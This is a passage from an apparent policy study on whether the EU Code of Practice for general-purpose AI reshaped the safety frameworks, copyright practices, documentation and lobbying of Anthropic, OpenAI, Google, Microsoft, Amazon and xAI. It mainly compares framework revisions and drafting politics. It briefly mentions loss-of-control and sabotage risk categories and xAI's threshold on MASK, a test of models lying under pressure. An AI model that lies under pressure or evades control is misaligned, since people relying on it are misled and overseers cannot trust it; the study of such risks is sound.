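The list of risks did change. In December, Anthropic wrote that the framework covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. On a transparency page updated in July 2026, Anthropic described the framework in nearly the same words but added harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. Anthropic may have revised the framework, or it may have left manipulation out of the December announcement, which was aimed at Californians. In either case, the Code is the most likely reason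 that manipulation appears on the page. The framework covers Anthropic's "frontier models", and the description does not limit it to Europe.

The voluntary policy is narrower than the compliance framework. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, including AI research. Anthropic also studies cyberattacks, but only the compliance framework has tiers for them, and the same is true of manipulation. So regulation seems to have widened the range of risks for which Anthropic has formal tiers, though California's rules could explain the inclusion of cyberattacks as easily as Europe's.

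Anthropic now also reports tests under both frameworks when it releases a model. It did so in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview and in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The June report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), has a section on malicious influence campaigns in which the model acts as an agent. A company that took the Code's manipulation risk seriously would run tests like these. The results concern the model that customers everywhere use, so these tests are the best candidate for a practice that the Code spread beyond Europe. The evidence is not conclusive, since Anthropic was already working on election integrity and other misuse.

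The card's opening pages contain little else specific to Europe. One sentence names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's models in the European Economic Area. According to another passage, Anthropic's web crawler follows websites' instructions about copying and does not enter password-protected pages. The Code's copyright chapter covers web crawling, but the passage does not indicate when Anthropic began these practices.

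Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy. The February 2026 version separates the safeguards that Anthropic will pursue whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of nonbinding public goals. Anthropic explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as danger approaches. The Code did not prevent this, because it lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable.

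The same revision introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The interval resembles the Code's rule that signatories update their Model Reports at least every six months. However, Anthropic traces the idea to a report on its safeguards that it wrote in May 2025, before the Code was final. It also goes beyond what the Code asks by putting the Risk Reports online, with some redactions.

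### OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI took longer, publishing its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, ten months after announcing that it would sign and about two months before the Commission could enforce the Act. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation and said the new document applies relevant parts of it to "specific regulatory obligations".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI has to write under the Code. Its definition of systemic risk uses the Code's four risk categories, but also includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident, figures taken from the Californian law.

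OpenAI sets out tiers for three of the four categories. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The tiers for loss of control are provisional, except those for AI systems that improve themselves.

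OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, because a campaign involves many accounts and posts over time, which a test of the model alone may miss. But OpenAI had signed the safety chapter, which calls for an assessment of manipulation before release. The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more. On the public evidence, OpenAI had done least on the risk where it had the least existing work to build on, as one would expect if its compliance were selective.

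Other passages are also looser than the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI's practice seems better than this wording, since the Future of Life Institute singles out OpenAI's external testing as a strength. OpenAI lists security protections such as encryption, approval by more than one person and restricted network access, but it does not name the attackers they are meant to stop, which a Security Goal would do. The institute's reviewers wanted more measurable thresholds and recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safety.

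The framework is unusually clear about geography. Risk assessments and safeguards apply to the covered models that OpenAI releases, with no regional limit, and in some cases to models it uses internally. Three arrangements are for Europe only:

- OpenAI updates a Model Report after release if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds, and decides every six months whether its most capable models need an update. It limits this commitment to models subject to the AI Act.
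- The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, answers for compliance in California.
- If OpenAI finds that it is not following the Code, it will draw up a plan to put that right.

This division, with testing applied everywhere and paperwork only in Europe, is roughly what non-divisibility predicts. But by May 2026 Californian law also required OpenAI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so only the parts that go beyond that law can count as evidence of European influence.

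On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its account of how its work fits the Code. Most of the work it lists is older than the Code: testing before release, system cards, the Red Teaming Network, the Preparedness Framework, and the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The main addition is the governance framework. OpenAI describes the Code as covering transparency, safety and security, but leaves out copyright, the subject of one of the three chapters it signed. It also does not mention the summary of training content that the Act requires. These omissions do not prove a breach, but the post gives no evidence that the copyright chapter changed anything.

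In the same post, OpenAI reports a more concrete change in how it labels AI-generated media, which the EU's other code covers. It is extending its hidden watermarks and attached records of origin from images to audio, and is working on text. Even this change builds on earlier practice, because OpenAI began attaching such records to images from its DALL-E 3 model in 2024.

### Releases in Europe

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same parameters but different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and offers it only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Safeguards can also be changed quickly. Anthropic revised how one of Fable 5's new safeguards worked within two days of the release. A developer could therefore make a European version easily,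 without a new training run. But Anthropic divided access by how much it trusted the customer, and the system card describes no difference in access between Europe and elsewhere.

The best-documented interruption to Fable 5's availability was a US export-control order. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the model suspended within days of its release in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

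OpenAI treats European customers differently in some ways, though the examples it gives are extra services. When it announced it would sign the Code, it already offered to store customers' data in the EU. In May 2026, it began a programme to give European cyber agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure its most advanced models for cyber defence. Its compliance documents don't record launch dates by country, so they don't show whether particular features reached Europe late.

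### Positions on American law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. It argued that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and later added that a law stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments as competition intensifies. It wants Congress to pass a similar national law requiring published frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protection, with the duties limited to the largest developers. In a separate policy proposal, Anthropic opposed any federal law that overrides state laws, unless that law is at least as strict as the proposal's strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic would limit the override to the matters that Congress had chosen to regulate.

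Anthropic probably signed the Code and supported SB 53 because both ask for things it was already doing and would like competitors to do. Its support for the Californian law appears to fit Vogel's prediction that a company that complies abroad will ask for similar rules at home, but the order of events suggests that signing the Code was not the cause. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it referred to its earlier call for transparency rules across the industry, so it already wanted such rules. In December it defended SB 53 by pointing to its own practices and those of other developers, and did not mention European obligations.

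OpenAI's position is harder to read as support. It complies with California's law, and using one document for both jurisdictions should make further laws of this kind cheaper to comply with. It has also called for global institutions that could slow AI development when needed. But the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' stance on legislation, and it urged OpenAI to align its policy positions with its safety commitments. The institute collected evidence up to June 2026, almost a year after OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code, and its reviewers did not report that compliance had led OpenAI to advocate similar law at home.

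### Change, record or paperwork

The Code may have changed what these companies do worldwide, recorded what they were already doing, or only added European paperwork. For Anthropic, the documents mostly support the second possibility. Anthropic also claims that its policy helped inform the Code and the laws in California and New York. The company has an interest in taking this credit, but the dates are consistent with its claim, as is Soder and Prović's emphasis on continuity. Crum's experimentalist theory describes this history better than the idea that Europe simply exported its rules.

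The exception is the inclusion of harmful manipulation, which appears to come from the Code and applies to Anthropic's frontier models generally. This is a small piece of evidence for a de facto Brussels effect.

When Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026, it kept a separate framework for its legal duties. If competition weakens voluntary standards further, the Code and the state laws may preserve practices that the companies began on their own. None of the published documents shows this happening yet, and it would be hard to separate Europe's contribution from California's.

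OpenAI's response appears to combine existing practice with a larger share of European paperwork. An Irish board has its own oversight role, and OpenAI promises Model Report updates only for the EU. OpenAI has added manipulation to its governance framework as a category, but without the tiers or estimates that would affect a decision to release a model. This is weaker evidence of change than Anthropic's list, which has tiers. If OpenAI adopts tiers for manipulation and also applies them before releases outside Europe, the case that Europe influenced it will be much stronger.

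## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: full signature by the large cloud companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop general-purpose AI models and also run the cloud services through which many European businesses rent computing power and buy access to AI. All three signed the whole Code, but Google published its objections along with its decision. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for a weaker text during the drafting, which affects how much their signatures show about European influence.

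### What the companies said

On 18 July 2025, the day Meta said it would not sign, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company probably would but still needed to read the documents. He said he wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*).

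On 31 July, Microsoft confirmed its decision to sign. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive (2025), Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, wrote that signing would build trust in the company's models, support the European AI ecosystem and demonstrate its long-standing compliance with EU law. Linde added that the AI Act was complex and would benefit from simplification, but did not object to any particular commitment in the Code.

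Amazon appears to have published no explanation for signing.

Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the Code, in a post by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. The post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, is the most critical of the statements. Walker warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe. He cited departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

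### Google's three objections

Walker did not say which copyright measures depart from EU law, but Google's earlier lobbying suggests what he may have meant. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, reports that Google argued in a paper on the drafts that the proposed measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law by making Google prove its compliance. The drafters later softened some of those measures.

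The final copyright chapter is still fairly specific. Signatories must keep their web crawlers away from sites known for publishing copyrighted works without permission and must not bypass paywalls, as Andrews explains in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the final version had worsened the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs.

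Walker's objection about approvals is harder to match to the Code's text, because a developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model. He may have meant the time the Code expects developers to spend on testing, which would delay a company that would otherwise have tested for a week.

Google had already won some concessions on trade secrets. The law firm Freshfields lists the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information among the main changes to the transparency chapter after the third draft. Andrews notes that regulators must state a legal basis when they ask for a developer's documentation. But the AI Office still receives a great deal of sensitive material about the most advanced models, and Google has to trust the office to protect it.

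Walker said Google was signing anyway because the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first, and because Google hoped that the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. He also estimated that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034. These reasons explain why Google could accept the Code, but not what it would gain by signing.

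Signing probably brings influence over how the AI Office applies the Code. Google promised to work with the office to keep the Code proportionate, and signatories have a taskforce for discussing such matters. Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, says in Gross (2025), *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard*, that the large AI companies are probably attaching themselves to a framework they can work with and perhaps influence. If Google had refused to sign, it would also have had to show that its own methods were adequate.

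MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would sign the code without opting out of any measure. It could have signed only the chapters it liked, as xAI did. Because Google had publicly criticised the copyright chapter, its signature is better evidence of the European market's pull than that of a company that signed because it already agreed with everything.

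Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, describe Google's habit of complaining about rules before complying with them. When the EU gave people a right to have personal information removed from search results, Google at first claimed that it could not handle the requests, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

### What business customers need

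The cloud companies may also have a commercial reason to sign. A European firm that builds a recruitment tool on Google's Gemini has its own duties under the Act, and to meet them it needs the information that Article 53 requires Google to supply. Google can answer thousands of such customers at once with a standard document.

The Code provides a documentation form. Oliver and Bommasani, who led the work on the transparency chapter, explain in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the form marks whether each item is intended for companies building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities.

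Google uses this arrangement. Its help page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, lets all three groups ask about the information in the form and cites the relevant measure of the Code. It also directs people with copyright complaints to a separate mechanism. The page is direct evidence that Google has put parts of the Code into practice, including on copyright, where the trade group had criticised the final text. But Google set up the page for European authorities and for companies that the Act covers, so it doesn't show that customers elsewhere get the same documents.

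Microsoft has changed its contracts because of a different part of the Act. Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* describes new terms that forbid customers to use its AI for practices the Act bans. The company also wrote sales guidance so that its staff would not market general-purpose AI for those uses. On a customer page, *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*, Microsoft promises to make clear which of the other developers' models it sells can label their output as AI-generated. The code it mentions there is the one on AI-generated content.

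Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves more of the work to its customers. AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025) encourages them to assess thoroughly which of the Act's obligations apply to them. According to Digital Watch, AWS also gives them guidance, safety filters and "service cards" that describe its models. If someone sues a customer because the output of one of Amazon's own Nova models infringes copyright, Amazon covers the claim without a cap. The Code's copyright chapter also addresses infringing output.

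This shows that the cloud companies compete partly by making it easier for their customers to comply with the law, but not that customers asked them to sign the Code. Microsoft came closest to saying so when it remarked on building trust in its models, and any other link between customer demand and signing is inferred.

Even if the inference is correct, it explains only part of what the companies signed. Customers can use the documentation form, but Model Reports under the safety chapter go to the AI Office. Cloud companies also sell models made by others, and a customer who uses one of those needs documents from its developer.

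### How developers took part in the drafting

The Code's drafters had unusually wide discretion. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that EU legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the provisions rather vague. The companies therefore had more to gain from influencing the Code than they would have under a more detailed law.

The drafting of the Code ran from September 2024 to July 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. It also lists workshops for model developers among the main features of the process.

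Those workshops became the main source of complaint. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, made up nearly half of the organisations invited. About 350 other organisations, including campaign groups, publishers and small businesses, could not attend and reportedly never received the minutes. In their own meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance, then vote for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

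Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, when it told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but the developers had direct access to the people writing the text, which probably mattered more.

On 30 June 2025, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works on European AI policy at The Future Society, alleged that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. They also argued that Commission officials had come to measure the Code's success by how many big companies signed, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign.

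Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*, reported on 10 June that the Commission was holding bilateral talks to secure the support of leading AI companies, which had not yet seen the critical copyright parts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice*, then reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others would see the final version on 2 July, eight days before the public did. The talks were meant to persuade these companies to sign, but their early access does not show that they changed the text.

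The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The lead consultancy, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working for the AI Office. This is weaker evidence of influence, because the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised participants' comments. An expert whom the groups consulted also said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

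### What the drafters weakened

The table compares measures in the earlier drafts with their replacements in the third draft of March 2025.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
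| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |
| Performance indicators for the commitments | Included | Dropped, with stronger reporting commitments instead |

The change on discrimination is the easiest to connect to lobbying. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* shows that large-scale discrimination was on the original list of systemic risks. Google and Microsoft then used identical wording to ask the drafters to make it optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft did so, requiring developers to consider the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The drafters may have had their own reasons for the change.

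That month, members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were reinterpreting and narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed on (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025).

The final version changed direction in some respects. Freshfields found that the drafters had replaced "best efforts" with firmer commitments throughout the copyright chapter. The drafters also cut the safety commitments from 16 to ten, though partly by merging them. Brando Benifei, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, said that parliamentarians had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The final Code includes fundamental rights among the further risks that signatories must consider.

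But Benifei said that the developers had obtained "important concessions". He and several colleagues alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks. In a letter, they asked why most developers had reportedly received the full final draft when the Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes.

### The Commission's reply

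The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part through the same channels (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to accept, since the developers had their own workshops.

A better defence of the workshops is that the developers know most about how their models work, and a code they could not follow in practice would not help anyone comply. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. The chairs stressed that they had no financial interests in the outcome, and said that feedback from industry, academia and civil society had substantially changed the drafts.

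Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records a different criticism from people who praised the process as inclusive. They thought the drafting moved too fast and required too much technical knowledge for many participants to contribute. Both problems would have given large companies an advantage even without private meetings.

### What the lobbying does to the test

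Suppose a draft measure would cost a company 10, and the company persuades the drafters to replace it with one that costs 3. Its signature then shows only that access to the European market on the Code's terms is worth at least 3 to it. The company might still have signed if the drafters had refused, but nobody outside it can know.

This weakens the signatures as evidence of trading up. They should count least for the copyright measures and the treatment of discrimination, where the drafts moved towards what Google and Microsoft wanted. They should count more for independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities. That requirement survived with exceptions, and a participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted it, but far less than the copyright rules.

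The companies did not get everything they asked for, either. The trade group still called the final Code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Google's signature is some evidence of European influence, because it covers commitments that Google had tried and failed to remove. Whether they affect anyone outside Europe depends on what Google did next.

### What changed after signing

The most relevant change at Google concerns harmful manipulation, a risk that Anthropic later listed in its compliance framework. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, less than two months after Google announced that it would sign the code. The revision added a threshold, absent from the February version, for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

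The new manipulation threshold applies to Google's frontier models generally, so the Code may have spread this practice beyond Europe. Google DeepMind presented the threshold as building on its own research into manipulation, and might have added it without the Code. But manipulation had been on the Code's list of systemic risks since the first draft, so Google had known for months that it would probably need such a threshold. Given this timing, the Code likely influenced the change, or at least when Google made it.

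Amazon's documents show less change. In October 2025, three months after signing the Code, Amazon described its safety practices for a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names three critical areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and the automation of AI research. It has no separate category for manipulation or loss of control, both of which the Code requires signatories to assess. In its answers on risk, security and transparency, Amazon repeatedly cites its own safety framework but never the Code.

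Amazon was not necessarily breaking its commitments, because the first-year grace period had not ended. It was already doing some of what the Code requires. Two outside organisations had tested its Nova Premier model: Nemesys Insights for weapons risks and METR for the ability to automate AI research. On this evidence, the Code mostly described what Amazon already did, and Amazon had not yet visibly adopted the requirements that were new to it.

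Google's products have sometimes reached Europe late, both before and after the Code. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. AI Mode, a search feature built on Gemini, became available across the United States in May 2025 and in Germany in October. Neither delay is evidence that the Code has held back a Google release. The Bard delay had to do with privacy law, and the AI Mode delay affected only the product, since Gemini models were already available in the EU.

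## xAI: the safety chapter only

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, said in a post on X on 31 July 2025 that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Code's chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach", without naming any particular measure. Reuters asked outside office hours whether xAI would sign the other two chapters and got no reply, according to Shah in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

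The European Commission responded, in a sentence under its list of signatories, that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". The duties in Article 53 still apply to xAI in full.

### What xAI declined

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains one commitment with three measures. A signatory documents each model before placing it on the market, gives the right people access to the information, and keeps the records accurate and secure. It keeps old versions of the records for ten years after the model's release. If a firm building on the model needs more information to understand its limits or to comply with the Act, the signatory normally answers within 14 days. The chapter encourages signatories to publish some of this information but doesn't require it.

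Most of the work is filling in the *Model Documentation Form*, which starts with the model's name and ends with the computing power needed to run the model. Many answers are short. The form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on how the developer trained it.

Business customers receive practical information such as release dates, permitted uses, required hardware, the types of training data and how the developer cleaned the data. They learn the model's size only as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters, while the AI Office can request the number to two significant figures. Only the authorities can ask how the developer obtained its data, why it made its main design choices, and how much computation and energy training took. They can also ask how the developer checked its data for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

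The copyright chapter has five measures:

- Policy: the signatory writes a single copyright policy for all the models it places on the EU market and makes particular staff responsible for it.
- Lawful crawling: its web crawlers respect paywalls and skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- Opt-outs: its crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner marks pages that automated visitors should leave alone. They also follow other widely adopted machine-readable signals, including ones attached to individual works.
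- Output: it takes technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and its terms of use forbid infringing uses.
- Complaints: it gives rightsholders a contact point and deals with their complaints within a reasonable time.

The third measure puts into practice a 2019 EU copyright directive, which allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The chapter's crawling rules cover crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. The chapter leaves material that third parties scraped independently to copyright law.

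xAI was not alone in objecting. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright, though it agreed that models shouldn't reproduce protected works or learn from pirated ones. The trade group that complained about the final rules on opt-outs also thought the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, as Andrews reports. Its judgement of the chapters was therefore rather like xAI's.

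### Whether the copyright duty covers training abroad

The EU's legislators addressed foreign training in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's articles (European Commission, *Recital 106*). Under the recital, any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The legislators didn't want a developer to gain an advantage in Europe by training its model under laxer rules elsewhere.

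This conflicts with the basic principle of copyright that each country's law governs copying done on its territory. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) uses an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert. A company gathers its data and trains its model in Japan, where the rules on data mining are more permissive, and then offers the model in the EU. A European rightsholder who had opted out sues. It is uncertain whether a European court could hear the case. If it did, it would apply Japanese law to the training and would probably find it lawful.

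Defenders of the recital see it as a condition of market entry. They argue that the Act works like product safety law, so the EU can refuse a model because of how its developer made it, just as it can refuse a toy. Quintais objects that recitals are not binding and can't create duties that the articles leave out. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Japan.

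Some scholars have suggested a compromise under which the duty would apply if the developer scraped servers in the EU. But many websites keep copies on servers around the world so that pages load faster, and it may be impossible to establish which server a crawler visited. Quintais also argues that a company that ignored the recital would at most breach the AI Act and risk a fine, without infringing copyright.

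Meta and Google supported the research project, although Quintais declares that the work was academically independent. The dispute has continued since the brief, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still described the question as unsettled in October 2026. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) treats the dispute as a conflict between the EU's ambition to set global AI standards and the territorial nature of copyright.

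A European Parliament report proposes to settle the matter by barring models from the EU market if their developers did not follow EU copyright rules, wherever the training took place. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the proposal has no legal force and may conflict with world trade rules. The Parliament's report also calls for the territorial principle to be "adapted" to AI training, which suggests its drafters were not sure the existing Act already applies to training outside the EU.

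For xAI, the important question was whether signing would weaken its position in this dispute. According to Quintais, earlier drafts of the Code mentioned Recital 106 or hinted that signatories would apply the rules abroad voluntarily. The third draft dropped the reference, and the text could then be read either way. The final chapter is still ambiguous because its crawling measures have no geographical limit, but it ties liability under national copyright law to copying done in a member state.

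Signing might therefore commit a developer to respecting opt-outs in its American crawling when the law does not require it, while a developer that refuses can still argue that EU copyright law does not cover its American training. This is a respectable legal reason to reject the copyright chapter, though xAI's statement was too short to show whether the company had it in mind.

### Why xAI refused the rule that should travel furthest

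xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter but rejected its copyright chapter, whose crawling rules should spread further beyond Europe than almost anything else in the Code. A developer that wanted to respect opt-outs only in Europe would have to train a second model, the early fork that Siegmann and Anderljung described. Much of the safety chapter, by contrast, concerns what a developer does with a finished model.

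This is consistent with the theory, since a company has more reason to resist a rule it can't confine to Europe. But non-divisibility alone can't explain xAI's refusal, because the five large American signatories faced the same problem. Google signed even though it disliked the copyright rules.

Changing its data may have cost xAI more. A disclosure required by Californian law and attached to xAI's December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) gives some idea of what the company might have had to change. xAI trains Grok on public internet data, data from users and contractors, material third parties produce for it, and data it generates itself. It has been collecting data since its founding in March 2023 and began training Grok 4.1 in about May 2025, two months before the Code came out.

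New crawling rules would have come too late to affect much of that data. Grok 4 was also on the market before August 2025, so xAI has until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The rules would mainly have affected later models, which would have lost material from sites that opt out. A young company might mind this more than rivals that had gathered their data before opt-outs became common, but that is a guess. xAI has published nothing that would let anyone estimate the loss.

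Lawsuits are another possible reason xAI did not sign the copyright chapter. SpaceX, xAI's new parent company, reports in its *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for its stock market listing, that it is a defendant in a case over the alleged use of copyrighted works to train its models, and that more cases may follow. Signing would have given xAI little protection, because following the chapter does not count as complying with copyright law. It could even have increased the legal risk. Quintais suggests that if a developer fails to follow the opt-out signals specified in the Code, a national court might conclude that it has lost the benefit of the data-mining exception.

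But OpenAI had similar worries and signed. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics an OpenAI model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The SpaceX filing also came almost a year after xAI's decision and does not show that the company was facing such a case in July 2025.

Politics probably explains part of xAI's decision. Musk had served as a senior adviser to the US president, and xAI wrote about innovation in much the same way as other American critics of European regulation. But Fortune (2025) points out that Musk has also campaigned for stricter regulation of AI and has called it an existential threat since 2014. Supporting the safety chapter and condemning the rest is consistent with both positions.

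Cost is a weaker explanation for xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter. Filling in the form is cheap for a company of its size, and most of the sensitive answers go only to authorities bound by confidentiality rules. xAI may have refused because of the form's questions about data. Developers have to explain on the form how they obtained the rights to third-party data, unless they have already done so in their public summary. In its Californian disclosure, xAI wrote only that it has "the necessary rights", partly through buying or licensing some datasets. It gave the amount of training data as "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), whereas the AI Office could ask for the amount to two significant figures.

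The simplest explanation for both refusals is that xAI didn't want to commit to detailing where its training data came from. If so, this is the expected kind of selective compliance. But the Act still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, so refusing mostly postpones the argument about xAI's data.

### What the safety signature changed

xAI had more to change than OpenAI or Anthropic. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Its first framework was a draft from February 2025, in which xAI (2025) covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The update took six.

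In between, xAI released Grok 4, like earlier versions, without publishing any safety testing, according to Fortune. This did not breach the Code, which xAI hadn't yet signed, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The release came only weeks before xAI declared its support for AI safety.

xAI published its updated framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement about the Code. The framework set two numerical conditions for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

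The second condition is very weak, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI safety blog ailabwatch, adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It concludes that the framework would do very little to reduce risk. The post was first published elsewhere, and xAI had not replied by the time it appeared on ailabwatch a week later.

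The December version kept both conditions and added California's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework of 30 June 2026 made a larger change, citing the Code's safety chapter as the source of its terminology and list of main risks (xAI, 2026). It came about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control | The Code's four risks |
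| Conditions for release | Two numerical limits | The same two limits | Acceptable risk, with no published numbers |
| Full risk assessment | No set interval | No set interval | At least once a year |
| Attackers that security must stop | Motivated non-state actors | Motivated non-state actors | Non-state and state-sponsored actors, and insiders |

The June framework follows the safety chapter's risk assessment step by step, from risk scenarios to safety margin, in places almost word for word. In it, xAI promises to investigate serious incidents and report them to the authorities within the legal deadlines. It also commits to a documented Security Goal that covers state-sponsored attackers, which is more than the Code's minimum.

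xAI also removed a loophole. In December, it wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified using a particular benchmark. The June version allows a release only if xAI judges the systemic risks acceptable.

These changes are strong evidence of European influence. California's law can't explain a list of risks that xAI itself attributes to the Code, and the list's inclusion of harmful manipulation can't reflect existing practice, because xAI had none. The framework applies to xAI's frontier models in general, not just in Europe, so it should cover every version of Grok released since. xAI had only a rough framework before it signed, and the Code seems to have supplied most of the structure.

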